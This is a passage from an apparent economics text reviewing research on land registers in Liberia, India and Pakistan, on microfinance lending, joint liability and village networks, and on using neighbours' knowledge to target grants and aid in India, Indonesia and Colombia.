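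High fees can also turn an accurate register into one that replaces local rights, because families stop reporting changes, as in Quilmes, while courts and banks keep following the old entry. Rwanda's unregistered transactions suggest that even a careful first survey does not prevent this. Nobody has tested these features of a register separately, and Kenya, Rwanda and Benin differ in so many other ways that it is hard to say how much each feature contributes.

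### Outside investors in Liberia

The businessman in the example could take over the field because the register made it easy for him to find an owner. In *Legibility and External Investment*, Christensen, Hartman and Samii (2021) examined whether investors prefer land with legible rights. Many political economists expect them to, because investors can then find out whom to deal with. Other experts argue that customary land is easier to grab, because the people living on it have weaker legal means to resist.

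Liberian law maintains a private property system in some areas and a customary one in others. Christensen and colleagues compared how land clearing changed on either side of the boundary between them after the global food crisis of 2007 and 2008 made farmland more attractive to investors. Clearing increased more in the private property areas, and the extra clearing was related to outside investment. Their case studies suggest that investors chose these areas because they could more easily tell who held existing claims.

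The difficulty outsiders had in understanding customary land may therefore have partly protected it. It could also deter buyers or tenants whom residents would have welcomed. Land clearing shows where investment went, but not whether existing residents gained from it.

### Karnataka's Bhoomi system

India already had written records for most of its farmland when states began to computerize them. In the southern state of Karnataka, village accountants kept these records on paper. A farmer who needed a copy for a bank loan had to find the accountant and often bribe him. Around 2000 the state launched Bhoomi ("land"), which put the records in a database and sold printed copies at kiosks in subdistrict offices.

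Bhoomi's defenders point to early surveys of farmers, in which far fewer people reported paying a bribe at a kiosk than under the old system, and the wait for a copy of a land record fell from days or weeks to minutes. This was an improvement for anyone who had no influence with the village accountant.

Solomon Benjamin and co-authors reached almost the opposite conclusion in a 2007 study of Bhoomi. They reported that bribes had increased, land transactions took longer, and large players in Bangalore's booming property market had used the system to capture large amounts of land. Raman and Benjamin (2013), in *Property and politics in globalising Bangalore*, also dispute the official view that digitized titles strengthen poorer people's claims. *The Rhetoric and Reality of Transparency* warns that opening land information to everyone may leave weaker groups less able to protect their land.

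The two sides were partly measuring different things. The defenders' best evidence is about getting a copy of an existing entry, which a computer makes easy. The critics focused on changing an entry or buying land, which still requires approval from an official, who can ask for money. *Control, de-politicization and the eState*, a long case study of Bhoomi, found that the system mainly shifted control to senior officials. A villager may find it harder to influence a distant official than an accountant he has known for years, while a property developer may find it easier to deal with one office than with fifty accountants.

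Bribes for copies could therefore have fallen across the state while bribes for large transactions rose around Bangalore. The critics' evidence comes largely from a city during a land boom, so it is a poor guide to remote farming districts. The defenders surveyed kiosk users about the service, so their surveys could not have detected a tenant who had lost his land to a developer.

### Digital records and tenants in Pakistan

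The Pakistani province of Punjab had similar problems with its village record-keepers, the patwaris. In the World Bank's *In Pakistan and Beyond, Land Records Get a Digital Upgrade* (2017), Shahnaz Bibi, a farmer who spent two years getting a title to a small plot, said that they asked her for bribes. The province computerized its records in some areas before others, so researchers could compare areas that had the new system with areas that did not yet have it.

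Beg (2022), in *Digitization and Development*, used this comparison and found no change in who owned land. Landowning families became more likely to rent out land and to work outside farming. Farming families cultivated more land, mostly by renting it. An owner with a secure record probably worries less that a tenant will claim the field. An earlier draft also reported different kinds of rental contract and signs of higher crop yields across whole districts.

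These findings are good news, at least on average, for people in Moussa's position, even though the records protected owners. Some tenants may still have lost a field to others who could farm more land or pay more.

IGC's *Strengthening women's property rights in Pakistan brings opportunities* reports that digitization also raised daughters' chances of inheriting farmland by more than 50 percent in Pakistan, where only about 2 percent of rural women own land. However, the daughters who inherited married earlier, and fewer of them attended school or held a national identity card. Relatives may have responded to the stronger inheritance right by arranging marriages that kept the land in the family, though other explanations are possible.

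### India's drone survey of village homes

India's older land records mostly covered fields, which governments taxed, and left out the houses in the middle of the village. The national SVAMITVA scheme, which began in April 2020, is meant to fill this gap. Workers mark the boundary of the inhabited area with lime powder before a drone photographs it. The Survey of India turns the images into maps, which state revenue officials check on the ground, as IMPRI's *SVAMITVA Scheme* explains. Owners then receive property cards.

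Figures from the Press Information Bureau (2025), the Ministry of Panchayati Raj and New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, show that drone surveys have progressed further than work on property cards.

| Date | Villages surveyed by drone | Villages with cards prepared | Cards prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 320,000 | 161,000 | 24.2 million |
| August 2025 | 326,000 | 173,000 | 26.3 million |
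| March 2026 | 329,000 | 187,000 | 31.0 million |

By March 2026 drones had covered about 95 percent of the 345,000 villages in the scheme, but only 57 percent of the surveyed villages had cards. The Aarch News' *SVAMITVA Scheme* attributes the uneven pace partly to local verification, since drones can map a property but people have to establish who owns it. It gives a total of 32.4 million cards in July. Haryana had prepared cards in all 6,260 of its surveyed villages. In mountainous Himachal Pradesh, a reply to parliament from the Ministry of Panchayati Raj listed 13,920 surveyed villages and cards for only 364.

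By November, Chhattisgarh had completed 11,912 villages and prepared more than 1.1 million records, according to the Hindi newspaper Nai Dunia (2026). The same month, Nagaland Post's *SVAMITVA scheme* (2026) reported a deadline for covering all villages. A deadline could speed up slow offices, but it could also tempt officials to rush the visits in which residents can correct the map.

Such visits turn up many disagreements. Officials had surveyed 12,232 properties in Delhi's villages by July 2026 and considered 69 percent of them free of dispute, according to The Pioneer's *Govt to issue smart property cards for Lal Dora areas* (2026). Delhi's card lists the occupant's share of the property and the names of any co-occupants, so it can show that two brothers share a house. A widow living there would still be listed only if someone gave her name.

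The government also hopes that owners will use the cards to borrow. By August 2026, banks had made 11,147 loans based on the cards, worth 17.13 billion rupees in total, according to ANI's *SVAMITVA Scheme Maps 3.30 Lakh Villages; Rs 1,713 Cr Loans Disbursed* (2026). That is about one loan for every 2,900 cards. The average loan was about 1.5 million rupees, a large sum for most village households, so the early borrowers were probably among the better off.

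## Microfinance, repayment rates and village networks

Microfinance lenders make small loans to poor people without collateral, mostly women, and usually collect the instalments at group meetings. The idea spread from Bangladesh, where Muhammad Yunus's Grameen Bank grew out of a lending project of the late 1970s. Under the bank's original contract, borrowers formed small groups with joint liability, so members had to cover one another's missed payments.

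Joint liability lets a distant lender benefit from villagers' informal knowledge without collecting it. Villagers only have to choose their partners carefully. They don't have to tell the lender who is reliable, as they would if asked to rank their neighbours as entrepreneurs.

### Why safe borrowers choose safe partners

Ghatak (1999), in *Group lending, local information and peer selection*, works out what happens when borrowers choose their own partners. In the model, neighbours know how risky each other's projects are, but the lender does not. A borrower whose project fails has nothing and pays nothing. If it succeeds, she repays $r$, plus an extra $c$ if her partner's project has failed. When her own chance of success is $p$ and her partner's is $q$, she expects to pay

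$$p\,r + p(1-q)\,c$$

A higher $q$ lowers this cost, so everyone prefers a safe partner. But a borrower pays for a failed partner only when she succeeds herself, so a safe partner is worth most to another safe borrower.

Suppose safe borrowers succeed 90 percent of the time and risky ones 50 percent, and the extra payment is $50. Having a safe partner instead of a risky one saves a safe borrower $18 on average and a risky borrower $10. A risky borrower would therefore offer a safe one at most $10, perhaps as free labour, to be her partner, but the safe one would want at least $18. Safe borrowers therefore pair with each other, leaving risky borrowers to do the same.

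This sorting lets one contract in effect charge two prices. Suppose each loan is $100, half the applicants are safe, and the lender only needs to get its money back. A successful project earns $190 for a safe borrower and $340 for a risky one. Anyone who doesn't borrow can earn $45 in wages.

| Contract | Due if the project succeeds | Safe borrower's average gain | Risky borrower's average gain |
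|---|---|---|---|
| Individual loans, if everyone borrows | $143 | $42 | $99 |
| Individual loans, after safe borrowers leave | $200 | none | $70 |
| Joint liability | $131, plus $50 if the partner fails | $49 | $92 |

With individual loans, safe borrowers would gain $42, which is less than the wage, so they leave. The lender then has to charge $200, because only half of the remaining borrowers can repay. Under joint liability, safe borrowers seldom have to pay for a partner, so borrowing is worth more to them than the wage. Their return raises the share of borrowers who can repay from 50 to 70 percent. Risky borrowers also do better than they did when the safe ones had left.

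The extra payment a borrower makes for a failed partner cannot exceed what she owes on her own loan. Otherwise she would do better to pay off her partner's loan and pretend that both projects had succeeded. *Joint Liability Lending and the Peer Selection Effect*, by Gangopadhyay, Ghatak and Lensink, makes this correction to a later paper by Ghatak.

A more serious problem is that most microlenders also promise further loans to groups that repay. *Assortative Matching, Adverse Selection, and Group Lending* (2006) shows that the threat of losing those loans can reverse the sorting. Suppose the group in the example can borrow again as long as one of the two members succeeds, and that being able to do so is worth $100 to each of them. A risky borrower is more likely to need her partner to rescue the group, so a safe partner is now worth $30 to her but only $22 to a safe borrower. The risky borrower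 can therefore afford to pay a safe one to join her. This means we can't tell from theory alone whether joint liability sorts people the way lenders hope.

### Removing joint liability in the Philippines

In *Group versus individual liability*, Giné and Karlan (2014) tested joint liability with the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the Philippines. Its borrowers were women with small businesses, who met every week at a local centre and made their payments in front of one another. Centres usually started with 15 to 30 women, in groups of five. If a woman failed to pay, her group was responsible first, and then the whole centre.

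In the first trial, which began in August 2004 on the island of Leyte, researchers randomly selected about half of the bank's 169 centres, and the bank removed joint liability there but kept the weekly meetings. Existing clients had already chosen their groups under joint liability, so any rise in missed payments among them would have to come from weaker monitoring or pressure, not from a worse choice of partners. Clients who joined later made their choices under the new rules.

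The second trial covered 124 villages that the bank was considering for expansion. The researchers randomly assigned each village to joint liability, individual liability, or joint liability for the first loan only. The table compares individual with joint liability in both trials.

| Borrowers | Loans with money overdue after 30 days (%) | Estimated effect of individual liability (points) | Standard error |
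|---|---|---|---|
| Existing clients in Leyte | 3.1 | +1.1 | 1.1 |
| New clients in Leyte | 12.9 | +2.5 | 1.8 |
| Clients in new areas | 6.8 | −1.8 | 1.4 |

None of these effects is statistically significant. The estimate for new clients in Leyte is imprecise enough to allow for a rise of up to 6 points, but overdue money came to only about 0.3 percent of what these clients owed, and removing joint liability did not change that figure.

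The bank also kept more of its customers. Converted centres had about three more active accounts each, compared with an average of 15, although individual loans were smaller and total lending did not rise. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, conversion made centres 37 percent less likely to dissolve.

Ghatak's theory can explain the result for existing clients, because joint liability had already sorted them before the bank removed it, but as Giné and Karlan point out, it does not explain why new clients and new villages repaid just as well without joint liability. They suggest that social pressure may have been enough. A woman who missed a payment still did so in front of her neighbours, and she might want to borrow from them one day. The two contracts also differed less in practice than on paper, since the bank had already been lending to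 women in good standing while other members of their groups were in default. The trials are therefore good evidence that the formal liability clause is not needed, but they did not test lending without groups.

Removing the clause somewhat reduced what members knew about one another's repayments. In November 2005, a survey asked clients in Leyte about one another's payments over the previous three months. On average they were wrong by about two thirds of a missed payment per person. The error was larger in converted centres, by 0.09 among existing clients and 0.26 among newer ones. Members of converted centres were no worse at saying whether someone had missed any payment, and just as many knew what business she ran. This is some of the most direct evidence in these cases that people keep less track of their neighbours once a lender stops giving them a reason to. The loss was small and did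 not lead to more defaults overall, but clients with weaker ties to the rest of their centre were more likely to fall behind after the conversion.

With individual liability, some of the work of collecting payments moved to the bank. In the new areas, officers spent about 90 minutes more a week on this at each centre with individual liability than at each centre with joint liability, though this estimate comes from only 44 centres. There was no such increase in Leyte. Some officers also told the researchers that they did not want to lend in certain places without guarantors. The bank opened centres in 27 of the 43 villages assigned to joint liability, 23 of the 41 assigned to individual liability and 18 of the 40 in the mixed group. Only the shortfall in the mixed group approached statistical significance. If officers avoided the riskiest villages when loans had no guarantors, their judgement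 may have helped to keep repayment high.

### Repayment as a proxy for borrowers' gains

High repayment rates made microfinance famous. Lenders target repayment because they have to cover their costs. Repayment is also a proxy for whether borrowers are better off, since a woman whose business has failed will struggle to repay, but an experiment in Kolkata shows how it can mislead.

Most microlenders demand the first instalment within a week or two. In *Does the Classic Microfinance Model Discourage Entrepreneurship Among the Poor?*, Field, Pande and colleagues (2013) studied 845 clients of Village Financial Services, a lender to women in poor neighbourhoods of Kolkata. The women borrowed between 4,000 and 10,000 rupees (about $90 to $225) and met in groups of five, but each was liable only for her own loan. Half of the groups, chosen at random, began paying after two weeks as usual, while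 the other half had a grace period of two months. Both halves then paid every two weeks for 44 weeks and were charged the same total interest.

| Outcome | Regular loan | Loan with grace period |
|---|---|---|
| Started a new business around the time of the loan | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Average weekly business profit almost three years later | 1,579 rupees | 2,224 rupees |
| Had not fully repaid 24 weeks after the due date | 2% | 9% |
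| Had not fully repaid a year after the due date | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| Average debt outstanding a year after the due date | 70 rupees | 218 rupees |

The grace period raised profits by 41 percent but also more than quadrupled the share of clients who still owed money after 24 weeks. A manager who judged the two contracts by repayment alone would have kept the regular one.

Interviews with clients help explain both results. A woman who has to start paying in two weeks sets part of the loan aside for the first instalments. Two extra months let her put all of it into stock or equipment, which earns more but is hard to turn back into cash. On average, clients thought they would recover only 37 percent of their stock's value if they had to sell it in a day. One sari seller used the grace period to buy in larger quantities at a better wholesale price. In a bad month she earned as little as 300 rupees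 but owed 500 in loan payments.

Clients with regular loans spent more on home repairs. Some explained that they bought bricks and bags of cement a little at a time because these were harder to steal than money and easy to resell. The spending may therefore have been partly a way of saving for the next instalment.

One household in the grace-period group, which ran a tailoring business, bought a sewing machine and materials, began making ready-made clothes and found business contacts in another state. It finished repaying 24 weeks late, so the lender's records would show it as a worse result than a client who kept half her loan in cement and paid on time.

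Field and colleagues' estimates of the gain range from 29 to 57 percent, depending on how they treat a few very profitable businesses. Household income, which they measured separately, was also about 20 percent higher. The benefits went mainly to cautious clients, with no clear gain among those most willing to take risks. Clients with the grace period probably did not default because they had lost the habit of paying regularly, since they were just as likely as other clients to make their first payment and to repay at least half of the loan.

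Within the grace-period group, clients who defaulted went on to have profits about 15 percent lower than those who repaid. Repayment was therefore a reasonable guide to which borrowers were doing well under a given contract, but a bad guide to which contract was better for borrowers. Using it to choose between contracts would be a similar mistake to that of the inspector in the earlier teaching example, who used a correlation among teachers to choose how to pay them.

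The lender still had good reason to prefer the regular loan. It lost an extra 149 rupees per client with the grace period. This was less than two days of the average increase in clients' profits, but the lender received none of that increase. Field and colleagues estimate that it could break even by offering existing clients a choice between the regular loan at 17.5 percent interest and a loan with a grace period at about 37 percent, as long as the higher rate did not cause more defaults. If it caused even modestly more, no interest rate would let the lender break even. This may be why only 18 of 144 microlenders in a 2012 database allowed more than two months before the first payment.

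### Small average effects

Randomized trials of microcredit have not found the large gains that high repayment rates might suggest. Abhijit Banerjee, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman introduced six trials published together in 2015, from Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco, and described the effects as modestly positive but not transformative. Rachael Meager's 2019 analysis pooled seven trials and found that the average effects on profits and household spending were probably small and might be close to zero.

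Most of the trials measured the average effect of making loans available to a community, including many people who did not borrow, so any benefit to borrowers would look smaller. A small average effect can also hide large gains for a few people, such as those who already ran a business. Even so, the trials make it unlikely that near-perfect repayment reflects widespread escape from poverty. The Kolkata results suggest that early payments are one reason borrowers can repay without escaping poverty, because these payments protect the lender but discourage the most profitable investments.

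### When everyone stops paying

Repayment rates can also look excellent while borrowers get deeper into debt. Suppose a woman owes several microlenders a total of 500 rupees a week but can spare only 300. She takes a new loan of 5,000 rupees, which adds 100 rupees a week to what she owes and raises her weekly shortfall to 300. The loan covers that shortfall for about 16 weeks, and every lender records perfect repayment until the money runs out and she needs another, larger loan.

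Something like this seems to have happened in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Lenders there reported very high repayment, while many households had loans from several sources at once. In 2010, after reports that blamed suicides on debt and harsh collection, the state government issued an ordinance that stopped microlending. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Social Network Structure*, report that every household in their Hyderabad sample lost access to microcredit at the same time and no longer had to repay its loans. The ordinance was the immediate cause of the collapse, so the defaults that followed don't show how many borrowers would have failed to pay without it.

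Joint liability can make a collapse in repayment more sudden. The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate showed in 1995 that someone who would have repaid her own loan may default if she also has to cover her partners, because repaying only her share would not preserve her access to new loans. Giné and Karlan describe a test of this idea from India, where a Muslim organization issued a fatwa telling Muslims not to repay their microloans. Borrowers with several loans were more likely to default on those from groups with more Muslim members, where they would have had more missed payments to cover. In 80 percent of groups, either everyone repaid or nobody did, compared with only 20 percent of neighbourhoods. A group may therefore be close to complete default even when its payment record is perfect.

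Better records would help with some of this. A neighbour may know that a woman is borrowing from one lender to pay another, but each lender sees only its own loans unless they all report to a credit bureau. When missed payments on Indian microloans rose again in 2024 and 2025, the industry's associations limited how many microlenders could lend to the same person. Lenders can follow this limit only if they can look up a borrower's other loans, and even then they won't see what she owes a moneylender. In early 2025, Karnataka instead introduced penalties for coercive collection.

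### Villages with fewer ties

Microfinance can also affect people who never borrow. Banerjee and colleagues studied 75 villages in Karnataka where the lender BSS planned to start lending. BSS had reached 43 of them by the end of 2010, when the crisis in neighbouring Andhra Pradesh halted its expansion. The researchers surveyed the villages in 2006, before BSS arrived, and again in 2012. They asked villagers to name the people they visited, borrowed from, prayed with and went to for advice, among other things, and counted two households as linked if they had any of these ties.

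Villages that BSS entered lost more ties than the others. By 2012, the chance that any two households were linked was about 11 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, though this estimate is just short of statistical significance. Only 18.5 percent of households in the BSS villages had taken a loan. If only ties involving a borrower had been lost, nearly half of them would have had to disappear, which Banerjee and colleagues consider implausible.

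To find out who had lost ties, the researchers used a machine-learning model to predict which households would borrow if they could. The predictions were based on facts such as whether the household included a woman of eligible age and how closely it was linked to the local leaders whom BSS told about its loans. The researchers could then use the model to identify similar households in villages without BSS.

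| Households linked in 2006 | Effect of microfinance on the chance that they were still linked in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Two unlikely borrowers | −5.8 points |
| One likely and one unlikely borrower | −4.9 points |
| Two likely borrowers | −1.9 points (not significant) |

The loss of 5.8 points is substantial, given that 48 percent of the ties between unlikely borrowers survived in villages without BSS. New ties between these households were also less likely to form. People stopped going to each other for advice as well as for money.

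A woman with a microloan might visit her neighbours less because she has less need to borrow from them and her weekly instalments leave her with less to lend. It is harder to explain why two households that never borrowed from BSS should lose touch with each other, since if anything they should need each other more.

Banerjee and colleagues explain it with a model of how people meet. Much socializing happens in places like a tea shop or the town square, where people can't choose exactly whom they run into. They keep old friends and make new ones by turning up. When likely borrowers come less often, the square becomes less useful to everyone else, especially to people who hoped to borrow from them. Unlikely borrowers then come less often too, so they also meet one another less.

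In the model, the chance that two people meet depends on the product of their efforts to socialize. Suppose everyone starts with an effort of 0.8, so any two people meet with a probability of 0.64. After the lender arrives, likely borrowers reduce their effort to 0.7 and unlikely borrowers to 0.65, because the people they most wanted to meet are there less often. The probability of meeting falls to 0.49 for two likely borrowers and to 0.42 for two unlikely borrowers, so the largest drop is between people who have no connection to the loans.

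Other explanations fit less well. If borrowers had become too busy with new friends from loan meetings, ties between borrowers and non-borrowers should have suffered most. If people had needed each other less because the village had grown richer, incomes should have risen, but there was no sign of this among unlikely borrowers. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not be the right explanation or the only one.

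The Karnataka comparison has weaknesses. BSS chose which villages to enter first, and these were larger on average. The model also classified far fewer households as likely borrowers in the villages BSS entered than in the others, although a simpler method without this imbalance gave similar results. The researchers therefore looked for the same pattern in Hyderabad, where the lender Spandana had entered 52 of 104 neighbourhoods, chosen at random, in 2006 and the rest two years later.

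In 2012, households in the neighbourhoods that Spandana had entered first had about a fifth fewer ties. Ties between unlikely borrowers fell by 0.7 percentage points from 2.7 percent, and other ties did not clearly fall more or less. By then nobody had been able to get a microloan for two years, so the effect had persisted after lending stopped. The Hyderabad data are more limited, because the researchers had no survey of ties from before 2006 and partly inferred the network from questions such as how many families with five or more children each person knew. But the random assignment in Hyderabad makes it much less likely that the Karnataka result was due to which villages BSS chose.

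In Karnataka, microfinance reduced unlikely borrowers' debts to friends by about 560 rupees and their debts to self-help groups, in which women lend to one another, by about 840 rupees. Their microloans rose by only about 480 rupees. In Hyderabad, unlikely borrowers borrowed less from self-help groups and probably from moneylenders, but their borrowing from friends did not fall.

Households that were unlikely to borrow also became more vulnerable to a fall in income. When such a household's income fell by 100 rupees, it cut its non-food spending by about 13 rupees in the Hyderabad neighbourhoods that Spandana entered first and by about 6 rupees in those it entered later. Likely borrowers saw no such change. Banerjee and colleagues don't attribute all of this to lost friendships, since borrowers may, for example, have become less willing to help poor neighbours in other ways.

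The study did not test what people knew about one another, so it is only indirect evidence on informal knowledge, but neighbours who stop visiting and asking for advice will probably know less about each other's debts and health. However, other research has found that weekly loan meetings bring the women who attend them closer together. A lender that looked only at its own clients could reasonably conclude that it was strengthening the community, because the people who lost most do not appear in its records.

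### What loan officers know

Microlenders get soft information from loan officers as well as from borrower groups. Officers visit shops, remember who has been ill and can often tell an excuse from a real problem. Giné and Karlan note that it is unclear whether officers ask borrowers about one another's ability to repay, even at public meetings. Much of what an officer knows therefore probably comes from dealing with clients directly.

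Alejandro Drexler and Antoinette Schoar tested the value of loan officers' informal knowledge by studying what happened at a Chilean bank when officers went on leave or resigned. The officers' clients became less likely to get a new loan from the bank, more likely to apply elsewhere and more likely to miss payments. Lost information may not explain all of this, since an officer's absence also means fewer reminders. But the effects were smaller when the bank could plan for the absence, as with maternity leave, and when officers resigned voluntarily and had an incentive to pass on what they knew. This suggests that officers can hand over some soft information to their replacements.

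Discretion also gives officers room to favour friends or hide bad loans. Rodrigo Canales studied how microfinance officers in Mexico used their discretion. Some kept strictly to the rules, while others bent them for clients they knew well. Branches with a mix of the two styles did better than branches where one dominated. Canales attributes this to the tension between the two groups, since an officer who wanted an exception had to defend it to colleagues who preferred to follow the rules.

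## Asking neighbours and chiefs what they know

Instead of relying on joint liability, a lender can ask people directly about their neighbours and use the answers in its decisions. Governments can do the same. This brings informal knowledge into the record, but once money depends on the answers, people have a reason to distort them. For example, someone who cannot easily fake her own income can still exaggerate the prospects of her cousin's shop.

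### Ranking entrepreneurs in Maharashtra

Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, tested how much neighbours know about one another's businesses. They grouped 1,345 owners of very small businesses, such as tailors and grocers, in Amravati, a city in Maharashtra, India. Each group had about five owners who lived close together and knew one another well.

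The owners judged whose monthly profits in their group would rise most with a grant of 6,000 rupees (about $100). This is harder than judging who earns the most, because a successful grocer who already has all the stock she can sell may gain little from a grant. The researchers then gave the grant to a randomly chosen third of the owners. They compared recipients with non-recipients whom neighbours had ranked similarly, to estimate how much the grant raised profits at each level of the ranking.

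On average, the grant returned 9.4 percent of its value each month. For owners ranked in the top third by their neighbours, the return was about 24 percent measured by business profits and 30 percent by household income. The other two thirds showed no clear gain. Grant winners in the top third also worked about ten hours more a week, and allowing for this labour lowers their return to about 23 percent.

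The owners reported their own profits, so neighbours might have been repeating the same boasts the owners made to surveyors. But neighbours could also tell who had more household assets, which surveyors checked, and who would do better on a memory test.

A lender could instead predict returns from a detailed survey of owner characteristics such as education, assets and past profits. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reran the analysis and found a coding error in its comparison of the two approaches. The table shows the corrected estimates.

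| Basis for choosing the top third | Monthly return in profits | Monthly return in household income |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' rankings | 24% | 30% |
| Survey data | 26% | 40% |
| Both | 38% | 47% |

In the original article, the two sources were about equally informative, but in the corrected results the survey data predict better alone. Adding the rankings still improves the prediction, though the gain is statistically significant only for profits, so a lender that used only the survey would lose useful information. The rankings are also much quicker to collect, at about 20 minutes, and a group's average became more accurate with each extra neighbour, up to the four available.

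Masetto and Ubfal confirmed the main findings but found that the rankings worked slightly better for men. Among women, the difference in returns between the top and middle thirds was not statistically significant, perhaps partly because women made up only 40 percent of the sample.

### When a grant depends on the answers

The owners had no reason to lie about who would gain most from a grant, because those rankings did not affect who got one. The researchers then asked about income, assets and future profits, and told half the groups that whoever ranked highest on each question would get extra tickets in the grant lottery. This offer made individual rankings 34 percent less accurate and group averages 30 percent less accurate.

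The incentive to lie was probably modest. Everyone started with 20 tickets, and top-ranked owners received only one extra ticket per question, though participants did not know this in advance. People might distort their answers more if the rankings alone decided who got the money.

Hussam and colleagues attribute much of the distortion to favouritism. When people answered in private and were not paid for honesty, they ranked relatives about 0.4 places higher on a five-point scale than other group members, and close friends about 0.2 places higher. But this favouritism was no stronger when grants were at stake. Relatives gained about 0.3 places with a grant at stake and 0.5 without, while friends gained almost nothing with a grant and 0.3 without. Favouritism towards family and friends therefore does not easily explain why the stakes made rankings less accurate.

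Some people may also have misreported because the lottery favoured the richest members of each group and they wanted a poorer neighbour to win. Hussam and colleagues consider this possible but think it cannot explain all of the misreporting. The explanation is hard to test because any loss of accuracy tends to move poorer people up the ranking.

The researchers never let the rankings of who would gain most from a grant affect who received one, so it is uncertain how accurate this most valuable information would remain if money depended on it.

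### Paying for honest answers

The researchers paid people for their predictions using the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which the computer scientists Jens Witkowski and David Parkes published in 2012. This method sets payments by comparing people's answers with one another. The researchers couldn't check whether a prediction about a particular grant winner's return was right, because nobody can observe what she would have earned without the grant.

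Suppose Asha, Binod and Chitra are each asked whether Meena has the most promising business in their group. Asha's payment works as follows.

1. Asha answers yes or no, and predicts what share of the others will say yes. Binod and Chitra do the same.
2. The researchers take Binod's prediction, say 60 percent, and raise it by 10 points if Asha said yes or lower it by 10 if she said no.
3. They compare this adjusted prediction with Chitra's answer, and pay Asha more the closer it is.
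4. They also pay Asha according to how close her own prediction is to Chitra's answer.

For a prediction $y$, the score is $2y - y^2$ if Chitra says yes and $1 - y^2$ if she says no. The average score is therefore highest when $y$ equals the real chance that Chitra says yes.

Suppose Asha thinks Meena's business is the most promising. Her opinion is evidence in Meena's favour that Binod didn't have when he made his prediction, so she should expect more people to say yes than he did. If she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Chitra will say yes, an honest yes from Asha moves Binod's prediction to 70 percent and earns her an average score of 0.79, while a false no moves it to 50 percent and earns her 0.75. Her own prediction also scores an average of 0.79 if she honestly says 70 percent, but 0.75 if she says 90 percent.

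Asha earns more by answering honestly only if she expects the others to be honest too. If the whole group agreed in advance to praise Meena and to predict that everyone would praise her, they could earn more than an honest group. The researchers made this harder by seating each person behind a screen.

Hussam and colleagues told participants, without explaining the payment formula, that honest answers would earn them an extra 100 rupees on average, about two thirds of a day's wage. *Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016), an earlier field test, had found that honest answers did maximize expected earnings under the formula. But nobody in Amravati used it long enough to learn from experience whether lying would earn them more.

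When grants were at stake and people answered in private, the payments more than doubled the accuracy of their answers about others. Across private and public groups combined, the payments offset nearly all of the accuracy lost when grants were at stake, but this estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. In some groups, members showed one another their rankings after each question. This roughly doubled accuracy when nothing was at stake but had no clear effect when grants were. A person ranking her brother-in-law in front of him may feel pressure both to flatter him and to be honest.

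Neither method made people more accurate about themselves, but the payments were cheap. For the question about returns, they totalled about 17,000 rupees, or less than 40 rupees for each 6,000-rupee grant.

Pay also affects whether loan officers share what they know. Hussam and colleagues cite research from Chile in which officers withheld useful recommendations of clients for larger, more flexible loans unless the lender rewarded them for it.

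### Finding the poor in Indonesia

Governments that want to help the poor often cannot check incomes, because most poor people have no payslip. Many use a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from things an official can easily check, such as its roof or whether it owns a motorbike. But neighbours would know if a family with a good roof had nothing to live on because its main earner had fallen ill.

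Indonesia had reason to look for a better way to choose who received cash aid. Its cash programme began in 2005 and reached about 19 million households. The World Bank estimated that 45 percent of the money went to households that were not poor and that 47 percent of poor households received nothing. More than 2,000 village officials refused to take part because of disputes over the lists of recipients.

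In *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues compared three ways of choosing who should receive a single payment of 30,000 rupiah (about $3), a little more than a day's wage. They randomly assigned one method to each of 640 villages.

In the first group of villages, officials visited every household and applied a formula with 49 indicators, which on average explained about half of the variation in spending per person. In the second, a facilitator hung a string across the meeting room, with one end for the richest household and the other for the poorest, and villagers decided where to place each household's card along it. In the third, villagers held the same kind of meeting, but officials applied the formula to the households at the poor end before making the final choice.

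The researchers counted an error when a household spending less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices, did not receive the payment, or when a household spending more did.

| Method | Approximate error rate | Administrative cost per village | Cost including villagers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 30% | $146 | $153 |
| Village meeting | 33% | $65 | $110 |
| Meeting, then formula | 33% | $166 | $213 |

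The formula was slightly more accurate overall, but village meetings were at least as good at finding the very poorest. Alatas and colleagues estimate that the choice of method would make little difference to the poverty rate in a typical Indonesian programme. But villages that chose recipients at a meeting were much more satisfied. They made 60 percent fewer complaints than villages that used the formula, and staff had much less trouble handing out the money. The combined method cost the most and was no more accurate than the meeting alone.

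Favouritism does not explain the meetings' extra errors. In half of the villages that held meetings, only local leaders could attend, and the error rate was the same as in villages where everyone was invited. Leaders and their relatives, whatever their income, were less likely to be put on the list by a meeting than by the formula.

Fatigue was part of the problem. A meeting lasted about an hour and 40 minutes on average, and the facilitator presented the households in random order. The villagers were more accurate than the formula for the first households, but became less accurate as the meeting went on.

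Villagers also defined poverty differently. They tended to consider a widow poorer than other people who spent the same amount, perhaps because she had less chance of earning more. Their rankings matched households' ratings of their own poverty more closely than the formula's did, and contained information about spending that the formula missed. Some of the apparent errors in their rankings therefore came from this different definition. Spending is only a proxy for hardship, and the villagers may have had good reasons for not following it exactly.

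The small payment may have given leaders little reason to cheat. But Hussam and colleagues cite a later Indonesian study by many of the same researchers, which also concluded that capture by local elites was not a significant concern.

### Changing the answers to a poverty formula

Asking neighbours invites favouritism, but a formula can also be manipulated, and not always by the people it scores. In the 1990s Colombia began giving households a poverty score based on facts such as the condition of their homes, and reserved social programmes for those below a cutoff. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined how the scores changed over time.

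If nobody interferes, about as many households should score just below a cutoff as just above it. Suppose 1,000 households score one point above the cutoff and 3,000 score one point below. Real poverty is very unlikely to change that sharply at a cutoff set by officials, so someone has probably moved households across it.

Camacho and Conover found that this kind of jump appeared suddenly at Colombia's cutoff when local officials received the formula. It was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that some politicians were using the scores to win votes. Even before officials had the formula, some politicians had timed the interviews around local elections. The formula was supposed to replace local discretion, but local officials still collected and entered the data. A household with a falsely low score might never have changed anything about its home.

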